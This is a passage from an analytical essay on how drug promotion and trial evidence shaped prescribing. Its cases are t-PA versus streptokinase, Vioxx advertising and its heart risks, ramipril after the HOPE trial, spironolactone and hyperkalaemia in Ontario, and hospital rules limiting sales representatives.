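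The quality measure helped make the prescription almost automatic while the conditions that justified it for every patient were disappearing. NCQA was following the only large trials available, and many of the patients it counted did benefit. But a routine in hospitals' standing instructions continues until somebody removes it, and American guidelines have been slow to change. The 2025 American guideline on treating heart attacks still gives beta-blockers its strongest recommendation for all patients, whatever their ejection fraction. For patients whose ejection fraction is not reduced, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) makes the weaker recommendation that doctors should consider the drug. A separate American guideline from 2023 advises against long-term use in patients with chronic heart disease who have not had a heart attack in the past year.

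No new guideline had settled the matter by autumn 2026. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) released guidelines that August on rehabilitation, kidney disease and heart failure, but not on the treatment of heart attacks, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ESC Releases New Guidelines For Cardiac Rehab, CKD and HF* (2026). At the ESC's congress the same week, dropping beta-blockers for patients with a normal ejection fraction was still under debate, and a speaker from Ibáñez's institute in Madrid took the side in favour (ESC, *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients*, 2026).

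### Who pays to test an old drug again

Opening the blocked artery had become routine in rich countries by the 2000s, but the first large trial of beta-blockers in patients treated this way was not published until 2024. Generic makers had no commercial reason to run one sooner, and a negative result would have cut their sales. Howard puts the price of many beta-blockers at about $20 a month or less, so a patient who stops saves at most about $240 a year. The total saving across millions of heart attack survivors is large, but no single insurer or patient would save enough to pay for a trial of several thousand people. Generic makers face the same free-rider problem with promotion.

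Public bodies and charities paid for most of the research. Kristensen and colleagues list the Spanish national centre for cardiovascular research, the Swedish and Norwegian research councils, the Stockholm region, a Norwegian regional health authority, heart charities in Sweden and Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and a research institute in Kyoto. Academic investigators started all five of the pooled trials. None used placebo tablets, which keeps costs down and is partly why the results remain open to argument. Public health systems in Spain and the Nordic countries pay for most of their residents' care for life, so more of the saving from a negative result returns to the government that funded the trial. None of the five trials recruited patients in the United States, where the strongest recommendation for the drug still stands.

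## Two heavily promoted drugs, t-PA and rofecoxib

The biotechnology company Genentech began selling the heart attack drug tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA) in late 1987 under the brand name Activase. American hospitals took it up within months, at a time when only about a fifth of eligible older patients in New Jersey received a beta-blocker, a far cheaper drug, after a heart attack. In 1999 Merck launched the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx, and the next year it spent more on advertising Vioxx to the public than any company spent on any other prescription drug. Both drugs had a single seller with exclusive rights, and both spread quickly. In both cases, the results of the trials that mattered most to patients came out after a large share of doctors had already made their choice.

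### Two ways to dissolve a clot

In most heart attacks, a blood clot blocks an artery supplying the heart. The muscle beyond it dies over the next few hours, so a drug that dissolves the clot in time can save some of it. A mesh of the protein fibrin holds the clot together. Blood contains plasminogen, an inactive substance that the body can convert into plasmin, an enzyme that cuts fibrin apart. Clot-dissolving drugs (thrombolytics) speed up this conversion. Streptokinase, a bacterial protein, does so throughout the bloodstream. t-PA, a copy of a human protein, attaches to fibrin and works mainly on the clot. The main danger of both drugs is bleeding, especially in the brain.

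t-PA looked like the better drug. NEJM Clinician explains that doctors expected a human protein to cause fewer allergic reactions, and a drug that sought out fresh clots to cause less bleeding elsewhere. An early comparison called TIMI I also favoured it. The organisers stopped that trial because t-PA was opening blocked arteries twice as often as streptokinase, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. But an open artery is a surrogate outcome, something researchers measure because they expect it to go with the result patients care about, which here was survival.

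The Scientist's *Genentech's TPA Faced Tougher Test Before FDA* reported that on one day in May 1987, the FDA's outside advisers backed intravenous streptokinase but not t-PA. They agreed that t-PA dissolved clots but found no proof that it prolonged life or protected the heart. The FDA approved intravenous streptokinase in early November and t-PA a week later, after Genentech had supplied evidence that t-PA improved heart function. Asked to compare the two drugs, the FDA commissioner called them "very close to being the same". Genentech charged about $2,200 a dose for t-PA, while streptokinase cost about $200.

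From the start, streptokinase's label, the official text that limits what a drug's seller may claim, listed a reduction in deaths as a benefit. Genentech could not make that claim for t-PA until February 1989, and the two trials supporting it had not shown t-PA to be better than streptokinase, according to the Pink Sheet. Streptokinase also had the largest trial, *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), known as ISIS-2. Within five weeks, 9.2 per cent of patients on streptokinase had died of heart or circulation problems, compared with 12.0 per cent of those on a placebo infusion.

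### The launch of t-PA

Companies promoted both drugs: Genentech sold t-PA, and several companies, including Hoechst-Roussel and SmithKline, sold streptokinase. But each additional patient won by a sales visit brought Genentech about eleven times as much revenue as it would have brought a streptokinase seller. The Dorfman-Steiner condition predicts that the company with the higher margin will spend more on promotion, and Genentech did. It doubled its sales force from 75 to 150 for the launch of t-PA, making the force at least twice the size of SmithKline's acute heart care team.

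Genentech also hired 200 critical care nurses to teach hospital staff who should receive t-PA and how to give it. They worked with nurses and emergency doctors on every shift, as well as with cardiologists. Genentech's head of marketing told investors that the nurses became "excellent professional advocates" for the drug, according to the Pink Sheet's *Genentech Activase Use Is Up to 2,000 Patients per Week* (1988). Within two months, half of the hospitals in one survey had put t-PA on their formulary, the list of drugs their doctors may order. No other product in the survey's five years had reached that share as quickly. Genentech said that 97 per cent of hospitals with at least 300 beds had accepted t-PA by February 1988.

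In 1989 Genentech expanded its sales force to 300, hired Boehringer Ingelheim's 400 representatives, and enlisted 150 cardiologists to speak at medical meetings. First-quarter sales of Activase, its t-PA, rose 25 per cent from a year earlier to $48.1 million. The Pink Sheet's *Genentech Activase Sales Up 25% to $48 Mil. in First Quarter* (1989) reported that the chief executive credited marketing. However, in the same quarter the FDA had allowed the claim about deaths, which could also explain the rise.

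Pashos, Normand and Garfinkle (1994) examined the records of 65,011 heart attack patients from hospitals across the United States that contributed to a commercial data pool. In mid-1989, less than two years after t-PA was approved, 90 per cent of patients who received a clot-dissolving drug got t-PA and 10 per cent got streptokinase. Genentech had estimated t-PA's share of the market at about two-thirds in February 1989. The hospitals in the pool may not have been typical, and t-PA's share probably grew between the two dates. On either figure, most American doctors who used a clot-dissolving drug chose t-PA, which cost eleven times as much as streptokinase, with no evidence that more of their patients would live.

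Time's *Cheaper Can Be Better* attributed this to salesmanship, saying that most American doctors "bought the pitch". Cardiologists also had a scientific reason to prefer t-PA, because they knew it opened arteries faster. But European doctors had the same evidence and used streptokinase more often. This suggests that doctors' choices did not depend on the science alone, though European hospitals may simply have had tighter budgets.

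Promotion did much less to increase the total number of patients treated. Pashos and colleagues found that 11 per cent of heart attack patients received any clot-dissolving drug in the year to September 1988, and that the share reached 18 per cent two years later and stayed there. Genentech had hoped to enlarge this market as well as win it. Some analysts had forecast sales of up to $1 billion a year, but t-PA earned $151 million in 1988. That was apparently a record for a drug's first year, but the company had so much unsold stock that it stopped production for several months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Stops TPA Production Until '89* (1988). Medicare had declined to pay for the drug, so hospitals had to bear its cost for many older patients.

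### Two trials find no advantage

The first large comparison with streptokinase came in 1990. The Italian *GISSI-2* trial randomly assigned 12,490 patients to t-PA over three hours or streptokinase over 30 to 60 minutes. It also assigned half of them to heparin, a drug that stops new clots from forming. About 23 per cent of patients in each of the four groups died in hospital or had severe heart damage, according to NEJM Clinician (1990). When researchers added 8,401 patients from other countries, hospital deaths came to 8.9 per cent with t-PA and 8.5 per cent with streptokinase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

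ISIS-3 compared three clot-dissolving drugs in about 41,000 patients. Its results, reported in 1991 and published in *The Lancet* a year later, again showed no difference in survival, but there were more strokes with t-PA. A *Lancet* editorial concluded that no treatment had kept more patients alive than the "simple and cheap" combination of aspirin and streptokinase, as Friedman (1992) reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld.

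Genentech objected that ISIS-3 had used another company's version of t-PA, and that both trials had injected heparin under the skin some hours after treatment began, while American doctors gave it into a vein. t-PA leaves the blood within minutes, so a patient without enough heparin can form a new clot in the artery that the drug has just opened. The American College of Cardiology's *International Study of Infarct Survival-3* (2010) accepts the point about heparin. That point was a reason to run another trial, but it was not evidence that t-PA was better.

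Pashos and colleagues found that from 1991 t-PA's share of treated patients fell to 60 per cent, while streptokinase's rose to almost 30 per cent. Much of the shift came after the two trials, which had shown no benefit for the extra $2,000 in some 60,000 patients, but t-PA remained the most common choice. Genentech's contract with Boehringer Ingelheim's sales force ran until at least the end of 1991, so doctors moved away from t-PA because of the evidence while the promotion continued.

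### The GUSTO trial

Genentech responded with a third trial, GUSTO (Global Utilization of Streptokinase and t-PA for Occluded Coronary Arteries). It cost $65 million, of which Genentech paid $55 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New, More Expensive Heart Drug Outpaces Old Medicine in Test* (1993). GUSTO tested a new schedule for t-PA, giving the dose over 90 minutes instead of three hours, with two-thirds of it in the first half hour. *An international randomized trial comparing four thrombolytic strategies for acute myocardial infarction* (GUSTO Investigators, 1993) reported on 41,021 patients in 15 countries.

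| Treatment | Died within 30 days | Stroke from bleeding in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase, heparin under the skin | 7.2% | 0.49% |
| Streptokinase, heparin into a vein | 7.4% | 0.54% |
| Accelerated t-PA, heparin into a vein | 6.3% | 0.72% |
| Both drugs, heparin into a vein | 7.0% | 0.94% |

Across the two streptokinase groups, 7.3 per cent of patients died. The death rate with accelerated t-PA was one percentage point lower, a relative reduction of 14 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.9 to 21.3). Giving t-PA instead of streptokinase to about 100 patients would therefore save one more life. Death or disabling stroke occurred in 6.9 per cent of patients given t-PA and 7.8 per cent of those given streptokinase, so the extra strokes with t-PA cancelled only a small part of the benefit.

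A smaller study within the trial explained how the faster schedule saved lives. *Breaking the thrombolytic gridlock*, by the trial's chairman (Topol 1993), reports that blood flowed normally through the artery after 90 minutes in 55 per cent of patients on accelerated t-PA and 32 per cent of the others. About 4 per cent of patients with normal flow died, compared with 8 to 9 per cent of those with less. If normal flow lowers the risk of death by about 4.5 percentage points, restoring it in another 23 per cent of patients should lower deaths by about one point (0.23 × 4.5), as happened in the full trial. The surrogate that Genentech had relied on in 1987 turned out to be a reasonable guide to survival, but only when t-PA opened arteries fast enough.

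Genentech, which sold t-PA, had paid for most of the trial that favoured it, and Astra, which sold streptokinase, suggested that the design was biased towards t-PA. Topol, Armstrong and colleagues (1992) had described their precautions in advance in *Confronting the Issues of Patient Safety and Investigator Conflict of Interest*. The steering committee could not accept fees, consultancy payments or travel money from the five corporate sponsors until a year after publication, and the sponsors could not see the results as they came in. Genentech had a say in the early planning, but after ISIS-3 the committee itself added the group that received streptokinase with heparin injected under the skin, so that t-PA would be compared with the best-tested streptokinase treatment. In response to the complaint that the trial had speeded up only t-PA, Topol said that streptokinase causes a dangerous fall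 in blood pressure if doctors give it too fast.

Victor Marder's criticism was harder to dismiss than a competitor's because he was a member of the steering committee. In 1994 he argued that t-PA saved ten lives per 1,000 patients but caused four extra fatal or disabling strokes. This overstates the problem, because the fatal strokes were already counted among the deaths. He also told BioWorld that patients on t-PA had undergone bypass surgery eight to ten times as often as the other patients, which could have saved some of them. But *Cost Effectiveness of Thrombolytic Therapy with Tissue Plasminogen Activator* (Mark, Hlatky and colleagues, 1995) reported that 13 per cent of American patients in each group had a bypass during their first hospital stay. The survival benefit of t-PA was probably real, though small.

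GUSTO supported giving t-PA on an accelerated schedule, so it did not show that the doctors of 1989 had been right. They had mostly given the drug over three hours, the schedule that performed no better than streptokinase in GISSI-2. Promotion of t-PA came before the evidence, and researchers had tried the accelerated schedule in only about 1,000 patients when Topol and his colleagues described their plans.

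### What the extra survival cost

Opponents and supporters of t-PA calculated very different costs from the same result. Critics put the cost at $200,000 per life saved, because the drug added $2,000 per patient and saved one more life per 100 patients. Mark and colleagues instead calculated the cost per year of life. They found that t-PA added $2,845 to the cost of each patient's first year and an average of 0.14 years to life expectancy, since the few patients it saved could expect to live many more years. After they discounted future costs and benefits by 5 per cent a year, the cost was $32,678 per year of life saved, close to the $35,000 then usual for kidney dialysis.

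Genentech also helped fund this study. Its cost estimate varied widely when tested against less favourable assumptions. Varying survival at one year alone across its confidence interval gave costs from $18,781 to $71,039. The cost was $13,410 for patients over 75 with damage to the front of the heart, and $203,071 for those aged 40 or younger with damage to its lower wall. A hospital could therefore have used streptokinase for younger patients and lost little. At European drug prices, with t-PA at about $1,000 a dose, the average cost fell to $13,943. Much of the argument over whether t-PA was worth its cost was about the price Genentech had chosen.

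The trial restored t-PA's position, and Genentech's share of the American market rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent, according to BioWorld. *Genentech Buoyed by Drug Study* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that annual sales had fallen from $210 million in 1990 to about $180 million in 1992. They passed $280 million in 1994. Even if GUSTO produced only part of this increase, Genentech probably recovered its $55 million within a few years. A streptokinase seller would have earned perhaps a tenth as much from each patient it won, so a trial of this size would have been a much worse investment.

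Promotion cannot easily explain the recovery. The accelerated schedule was off-label until the FDA approved it in 1995, so Genentech could not legally promote it before then, and t-PA already had its 70 per cent by that time. Doctors must have learned of the result largely from journals, meetings and the press, unless Genentech promoted the schedule illegally, as some people in medicine suspected. BioWorld's sources thought a congressional subcommittee's preliminary inquiry in 1994 might be partly about the conduct of Genentech's representatives.

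Most heart attack patients in the United States still received neither drug. Astra estimated that treating every eligible patient would save another 15,000 American lives a year, while Genentech estimated that choosing t-PA over streptokinase would save no more than 2,000. Both companies had an interest in their figures, but the gap is large. Charles Hennekens, a Harvard professor who had worked on an earlier comparison, thought the dispute discouraged treatment by confusing doctors. In Europe, where streptokinase was more popular, the share of patients treated was about twice as high. A company gains when a patient switches from a rival's drug to its own, although the patient may gain very little.

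### Rofecoxib and consumer advertising

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's protective lining and can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Drug companies therefore developed COX-2 inhibitors, which largely spare COX-1. The FDA approved the first, celecoxib (Celebrex), at the end of 1998 and rofecoxib in May 1999. Vardeny and Solomon note that these drugs promised about the same pain relief as the older ones with less risk to the stomach. Patients with little risk of bleeding therefore had little to gain from them.

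Arthritis was well suited to consumer advertising because millions of people had it, could recognise their own symptoms and would take the drug for years. The FDA had also made television advertising easier in 1997 by relaxing its rules on how much risk information a broadcast had to include. Television spending on prescription drugs rose from $220 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 2000, according to KFF Health News. MediaPost's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Ad Spending to Top $2 Billion* (2000) reported that Merck spent $67 million on consumer promotion of Vioxx in the first four months of 2000. Merck spent $161 million over the whole year, the most for any drug, according to the Harvard Gazette (2002).

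Vioxx sales quadrupled from 1999 to 2000, reaching $1.5 billion, partly because the drug was on sale for only about seven months of 1999. Average monthly sales rose by a factor of about 2.3, which is still very fast. In 2000 Merck spent about 11 per cent of Vioxx's revenue on consumer advertising alone, and it also paid for sales visits and samples. Across the industry that year, all forms of promotion together averaged 14 per cent of sales.

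A study by the National Institute for Health Care Management, a research foundation, linked such campaigns to the growth in drug spending. Prescriptions for the 50 most advertised drugs rose by 24.6 per cent from 1999 to 2000, while those for all other drugs rose by 4.3 per cent, according to KFF Health News' *Study Finds 50 Most Advertised Drugs 'Contributed Significantly' to Increased Pharmaceutical Spending*. The foundation rightly called its evidence circumstantial, because companies choose to advertise new drugs whose sales they expect to grow. Vioxx's sales would have risen in its first full year on the market even without advertising.

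W. David Bradford and his colleagues came closer to isolating the effect by matching television advertising to monthly records from 57 primary care practices. They concluded that the advertising may have brought more people with osteoarthritis to the doctor and raised prescriptions for both Vioxx and Celebrex, according to AHRQ's *Direct-to-consumer drug advertising on television may have led to increased prescribing*. Firmer causal estimates require a change in promotion that is unrelated to the drug's sales.

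### Who took the new painkillers

Dai, Stafford and Alexander (2005), in *National Trends in Cyclooxygenase-2 Inhibitor Use Since Market Release*, asked whether COX-2 inhibitors reached the people they were designed for. They used national surveys of visits to doctors' offices and hospital clinics from 1999 to 2002, and sorted patients by their risk of stomach and bowel complications from an ordinary NSAID. Among visits at which a doctor prescribed a COX-2 inhibitor or an ordinary NSAID, the share with a COX-2 inhibitor rose from 35 per cent in 1999 to 55 per cent in 2000 and 61 per cent in 2001, and remained at 61 per cent in 2002.

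Among patients at the lowest risk, the share prescribed COX-2 drugs nearly tripled, from 12 per cent to 35 per cent. Patients who could have taken an ordinary NSAID accounted for more than 63 per cent of the growth in COX-2 prescribing. Low-risk patients remained less likely than average to get the new drugs, but the market grew mainly by adding people for whom the drugs' one advantage mattered little. This would suit a seller, who earns the same from a prescription whether or not the patient's stomach needs protecting. However, the study did not measure promotion, and a cautious doctor might also have chosen the drug that seemed safer for everyone.

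### Heart attacks in the rofecoxib trials

The first clear warning came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck funded to prove the benefit to the stomach. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in November 2000. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or rofecoxib at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use in osteoarthritis. Rofecoxib more than halved serious stomach and bowel complications, from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patients a year. But 0.4 per cent of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 per cent on naproxen. The journal's editors later objected that the article had left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group.

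Heart attacks were more common on rofecoxib than on naproxen in VIGOR, but the trial had no placebo group, so rofecoxib could have caused heart attacks or naproxen could have prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, but it would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to explain the difference, far more than aspirin does. There were few enough heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference. A company with no stake in the drug would still have had good reason to want a placebo trial before millions more people took it.

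In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart attack finding, and in April 2002 the finding was added to the label. The COX-2 inhibitors' share of prescriptions stopped growing at about this time. Doctors may have become more careful, or there may have been few new patients left to prescribe the drugs to.

The placebo comparison came from another Merck trial, APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It had 2,586 patients and used an ordinary dose. The organisers stopped it in September 2004 because patients on rofecoxib had about twice the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, with 46 events against 26 on placebo. Merck took the drug off the market on 30 September, as Managed Healthcare Executive reported. Rofecoxib had offered some benefit to patients at high risk of bleeding, but almost none to the low-risk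 patients who made up so much of the growth in its use and faced the same danger.

Merck funded both trials that exposed the harm, as Genentech had funded the one that rescued t-PA. Merck wanted a marketing advantage from the first and a new use for the drug from the second. Commercial sponsorship therefore produced important safety evidence, but only as a by-product, and the placebo comparison came more than five years after launch.

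### How fast each drug spread

Market share about two years after launch is the closest available to a common measure of uptake. Dai, Stafford and Alexander counted COX-2 inhibitors as a group, so the figures in the rofecoxib column also include celecoxib.

| | t-PA | COX-2 inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | Late 1987 | Early 1999 |
| Share of what | Patients given any clot-dissolving drug | Visits with a prescription for a COX-2 inhibitor or an older NSAID |
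| Early share | About two-thirds (February 1989) | 35% (1999) |
| Share about two years after launch | 90% (mid-1989) | 61% (2001) |

t-PA appears to have spread faster, but it had an easier task. Genentech needed to persuade a few thousand hospitals and their heart specialists, all of whom were choosing a treatment that had only just become standard. Merck and its competitor had to change the habits of office doctors across the country, who had prescribed NSAIDs for decades. Consumer advertising could help only the painkillers, since nobody asks for a drug by name in the middle of a heart attack.

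The figures also measure a drug's success against its rivals rather than its uptake among eligible patients. Between 11 and 18 per cent of all heart attack patients received a clot-dissolving drug in 1989, so with a 90 per cent share, t-PA reached between 10 and 16 per cent of all heart attack patients. Many of the others were ineligible, but estimates of how many differed. Genentech counted 600,000 eligible Americans a year, while Mark and colleagues later counted 250,000. On Genentech's figure, roughly a fifth to three-tenths of eligible patients received t-PA in 1989, not much more than the share in New Jersey who received a beta-blocker when eligible for one. On the lower figure, t-PA's uptake was more than twice as high.

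## How uptake changes when only the promotion changes

t-PA and the beta-blockers differed in much more than promotion. Hospital staff gave t-PA once, in an emergency, while a beta-blocker was a daily tablet for years. The gap in uptake between two such drugs combines the effect of promotion with the effect of every other difference, and nobody can divide a single gap among several causes.

Comparing more drugs only partly solves the problem, because companies promote the drugs they expect to sell well. Promoted drugs would therefore tend to outsell unpromoted ones even if promotion had less effect on sales than it appeared to.

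A better comparison follows the same drug in a place or at a time where promotion changed for reasons other than the drug's merits. Economists call this a natural experiment. Researchers have used differences in promotional spending between countries, hospital rules against sales visits, and patent expiry.

Many of these studies are interrupted time series, which compare the trend after an event with the trend before it. The usual model is:

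Y(t) = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T) × D

Here Y(t) is prescribing in month t, T is the month of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The starting level is a, the monthly trend before the event is b, any sudden jump at the event is c, and any change in the trend after it is d. If the same event happens in two places that differ only in promotion, the difference between their values of d estimates how much the promotion changed the speed of uptake.

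### Ramipril in Canada and the United States

The Heart Outcomes Prevention Evaluation (HOPE) tested ramipril, an ACE inhibitor used for high blood pressure, in patients who were at high risk of a heart attack or stroke but did not have heart failure. Researchers in Ontario coordinated the trial, which ran in 19 countries. The organisers stopped it early, in April 1999, because deaths, heart attacks and strokes were clearly less common among patients on ramipril than among those on placebo.

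The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in September 1999, tested spironolactone, a cheap older diuretic, in severe heart failure. Its organisers also stopped the trial early. The drug lowered the risk of death by 30 per cent, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of problems in treating heart failure. A French teaching paper, CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, calculates that treating nine patients for 18 months prevented one death. That is a much larger benefit than propranolol had shown after a heart attack.

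Ramipril's sellers promoted it through representatives, whereas nobody promoted the RALES result in either country. Majumdar, McAlister and Soumerai (2003), in *Synergy between publication and promotion*, used this contrast to separate the effect of new evidence from that of promotion. They analysed dispensing records from 1998 to 2001 and adjusted for the trends before each trial.

| | Canada | United States |
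|---|---|---|
| Spending on detailing per physician, year before the HOPE results | $18 | $13 |
| Spending on detailing per physician, year after | $27 | $23 |
| Growth in ramipril prescribing after HOPE | 12% a month | 5% a month |
| Ramipril's share of ACE inhibitors one year later | 30% | 6% |
| Growth in spironolactone prescribing after RALES | 2% a month | 2% a month |

The spironolactone row shows that use of the drug grew equally fast in both countries. This suggests that Canadian doctors' quicker uptake of ramipril was not simply due to a faster response to any new trial. Majumdar and his colleagues concluded that publication alone changes practice modestly and that promotion appears to speed up the adoption of evidence.

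The spending figures support this conclusion less well than the growth rates do. In the year after the trial results, companies spent 17 per cent more per physician in Canada than in the United States, yet ramipril prescribing grew 2.4 times as fast in Canada. Over the two years, they spent 25 per cent more per physician in Canada, $45 compared with $36. Spending also rose slightly more in the United States after the trial, by $10 compared with $9. If extra visits had driven prescribing, it should have grown at much more similar rates in the two countries.

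The timing of promotion could support part of the argument. In the year before the results, spending on detailing rose by 20 per cent in Canada and fell by 7 per cent in the United States, so more Canadian doctors may have had ramipril in mind when the results came out. The same money may also have bought more visits in Canada. The spending totals cannot confirm either possibility.

The gap in ramipril's market share after a year, 30 per cent in Canada against 6 per cent in the United States, also exaggerates the difference in growth. Prescribing grew by 12 per cent a month in Canada, or 3.9-fold over a year, and by 5 per cent a month in the United States, or 1.8-fold. If total use of ACE inhibitors had stayed level, ramipril would have started with about 8 per cent of the Canadian market and 3 per cent of the American one. On this rough calculation, about half of the fivefold gap (in proportional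 terms) existed before the trial reported.

### Marketing or the trial itself?

Ontario's public drug plan covers residents aged 65 and over, and its records show more precisely when the increase happened. Before the organisers stopped HOPE, doctors had never started more than 58 of every 100,000 older residents on ramipril in any month. The number jumped to 92 in May 1999, when newspapers reported the early stop, and had fallen to 63 by August. On 31 August the investigators presented their full results at a congress in Barcelona. New prescriptions then climbed to 304 per 100,000 in May 2000. None of the other eight ACE inhibitors on the plan showed an immediate change.

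Commenting on these figures in 2003, Louise Pilote argued that intense marketing was mainly responsible for the rise. She noted that it began in the autumn of 1999, before the HOPE results appeared in print in January 2000, and that promotion of the trial had reached both senior and trainee doctors in hospitals. Doctors were also giving ramipril to patients with heart failure, whom the trial had excluded.

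Yusuf and Dagenais, who had worked on the trial, replied that this ignored the evidence. HOPE had shown large benefits in many kinds of patients, and four separate analyses had found that treatment did not raise overall health costs. Earlier trials had tested ramipril in other conditions, including heart failure after a heart attack. Many Canadian cardiologists and internists had also got to know the drug by taking part in HOPE. Yusuf and Dagenais accepted that manufacturers promote favourable results and thought this was right.

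The early rise is weak evidence for Pilote's view, because doctors could have learned the results from the congress or the newspapers before they read them in a journal. The jump in May supports this explanation, since news reports without any published data were enough to raise prescribing by more than half for a month before the effect faded. But her point about heart failure has some merit, because a doctor acting on HOPE alone had no reason to choose ramipril over other ACE inhibitors for those patients, though the earlier trials that Yusuf and Dagenais cite gave some support.

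The strength of the evidence cannot explain why uptake was faster in Canada, since American doctors could read the same results. A possible explanation is Canadian involvement in the trial, which would have given doctors there direct experience of ramipril, trusted colleagues who vouched for it and more press coverage. The spironolactone comparison does not rule this out because RALES was not a Canadian-led trial. Promotion probably helped ramipril spread, but the difference of seven percentage points a month most likely overstates the effect of the extra Canadian spending.

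The comparison within the United States has a different weakness. Use of ramipril, which was promoted, grew by 5 per cent a month there, while use of spironolactone, which was not promoted, grew by 2 per cent. These are again two different drugs, ramipril for a broad group at risk of heart disease and spironolactone for people with severe heart failure.

### Spironolactone in Ontario

Spironolactone makes the kidneys remove salt and water but keep potassium. ACE inhibitors also raise blood potassium, and doctors often prescribe both drugs for heart failure. Very high blood potassium (hyperkalaemia) can fatally disturb the heartbeat, so patients on both drugs need regular blood tests.

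Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people in Ontario aged 66 or older. Among patients taking an ACE inhibitor who had recently been in hospital with heart failure, 34 per 1,000 received spironolactone in 1994. The rate rose immediately after RALES was published and reached 149 per 1,000 by late 2001.

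If all of that increase came after September 1999, spironolactone use in this group grew by 5 to 6 per cent a month, about as fast as ramipril use grew in the United States with representatives promoting it. Majumdar and colleagues' figure of 2 per cent a month covers all spironolactone prescriptions, including those for high blood pressure and liver disease, to which RALES did not apply. Among patients who resembled those in the trial, unpromoted evidence changed practice quickly. *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure* (Giordano, 2006) reports a large response in the United States too, where use for heart failure rose more than sevenfold.

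By late 2001 about 15 per cent of the Ontario group took spironolactone, but it is unclear how high uptake was among the patients for whom the trial supported it. RALES supported treatment only in severe heart failure, and hospital and prescription records do not show how many of the patients had it. Still, the example shows that a cheap drug can begin to spread within months without a promoter. Spironolactone may have had an easier start than most such drugs because doctors already knew it and the benefit in the trial was large.

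Spironolactone's rapid spread also caused harm. Among the same patients, hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11.0 per 1,000 in 2001, and deaths linked to it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. Juurlink and his colleagues estimated that Ontario had 560 more of these admissions in 2001 than expected from earlier trends (95 per cent confidence interval 285 to 754), and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120). *Study warns of danger of combining spironolactone and ACE inhibitors in heart*, a news report by Scott Gottlieb, gives smaller increases, threefold for admissions and twofold for deaths. The 1994 baseline predates RALES by five years, so some of the increase may have happened before the trial.

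Severe hyperkalaemia was uncommon in RALES. It affected 14 patients on spironolactone (2 per cent) and 10 on placebo (1 per cent), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doctors outside the trial prescribed spironolactone less selectively. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which 31 per cent of patients given the drug did not meet the trial's criteria, because their kidneys worked too poorly or their potassium was already too high. Such patients are the most likely to develop dangerous potassium levels.

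Juurlink and his colleagues found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure to offset these harms, but they could have missed a real benefit. The number of patients on spironolactone rose by 115 per 1,000. If treating nine patients for 18 months prevented one death, there would be about 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 over that period, which would be hard to detect in an elderly group with a high death rate from many causes. The true benefit was probably smaller, because doctors were treating patients who were older and at higher risk than those in the trial.

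A sales force might not have prevented the harm. Genentech's nurses taught hospital staff which patients should receive t-PA, but the FDA warned Merck for playing down the heart risks of Vioxx. A representative who is paid to raise sales has little reason to discourage prescriptions for unsuitable patients. The doctors in Ontario needed clear instructions about which patients to exclude and when to order blood tests, and neither publication nor ordinary promotion reliably provides them.

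### Hospitals that restricted sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, several American academic medical centres (teaching hospitals and the doctors attached to them) restricted visits by drug company representatives. The centres wanted to reduce conflicts of interest rather than change the use of any particular drug, so their rules are useful for measuring the effect of promotion. The rules varied in strictness and could limit gifts, control where representatives went in the buildings, or set penalties for violations.

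Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 centres with policies on pharmaceutical detailing (sales visits to doctors) from January 2006 to June 2012. They compared 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors not subject to such policies, across eight classes of drugs. The centres were in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania. These states together accounted for nearly 35 per cent of American prescriptions in 2015, according to the NIH.

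The researchers use a difference-in-differences design. They measure how much a drug's share of prescriptions changed at a centre after the rules began, then subtract the change among the comparison doctors over the same months. A new generic or a safety warning should affect both groups, so the subtraction removes its effect. The result estimates the effect of the rules, provided the two groups would have followed the same trend without them.

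Before the rules, the average promoted drug had 19.3 per cent of prescriptions in its class, and the average unpromoted drug had 14.2 per cent. The rules lowered the promoted drugs' share by 1.67 percentage points, or about 9 per cent of its earlier level. They raised the unpromoted drugs' share by 0.84 points, or about 6 per cent.

Stricter rules seem to have had more effect. Prescribing changed significantly at only nine of the 19 centres, but Psychiatric News (2017) reports that these included eight of the 11 with more stringent policies, compared with only one of the other eight. This pattern makes coincidence a less likely explanation. However, centres that chose strict rules may also have been encouraging cheaper prescribing in other ways, and the study could not assign the rules at random. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* describes the result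 as a direct causal link, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the design supports.

The 9 per cent figure probably understates the full effect of sales visits. The rules reduced visits, but doctors still saw journal advertisements and attended sponsored meetings, and their patients still saw television advertisements. Representatives also tend to have less access to doctors with academic ties, even without such rules. And a doctor who has prescribed a drug for years may continue from habit after the visits stop, so ending the visits may not undo all the effect they had when the drug was new.

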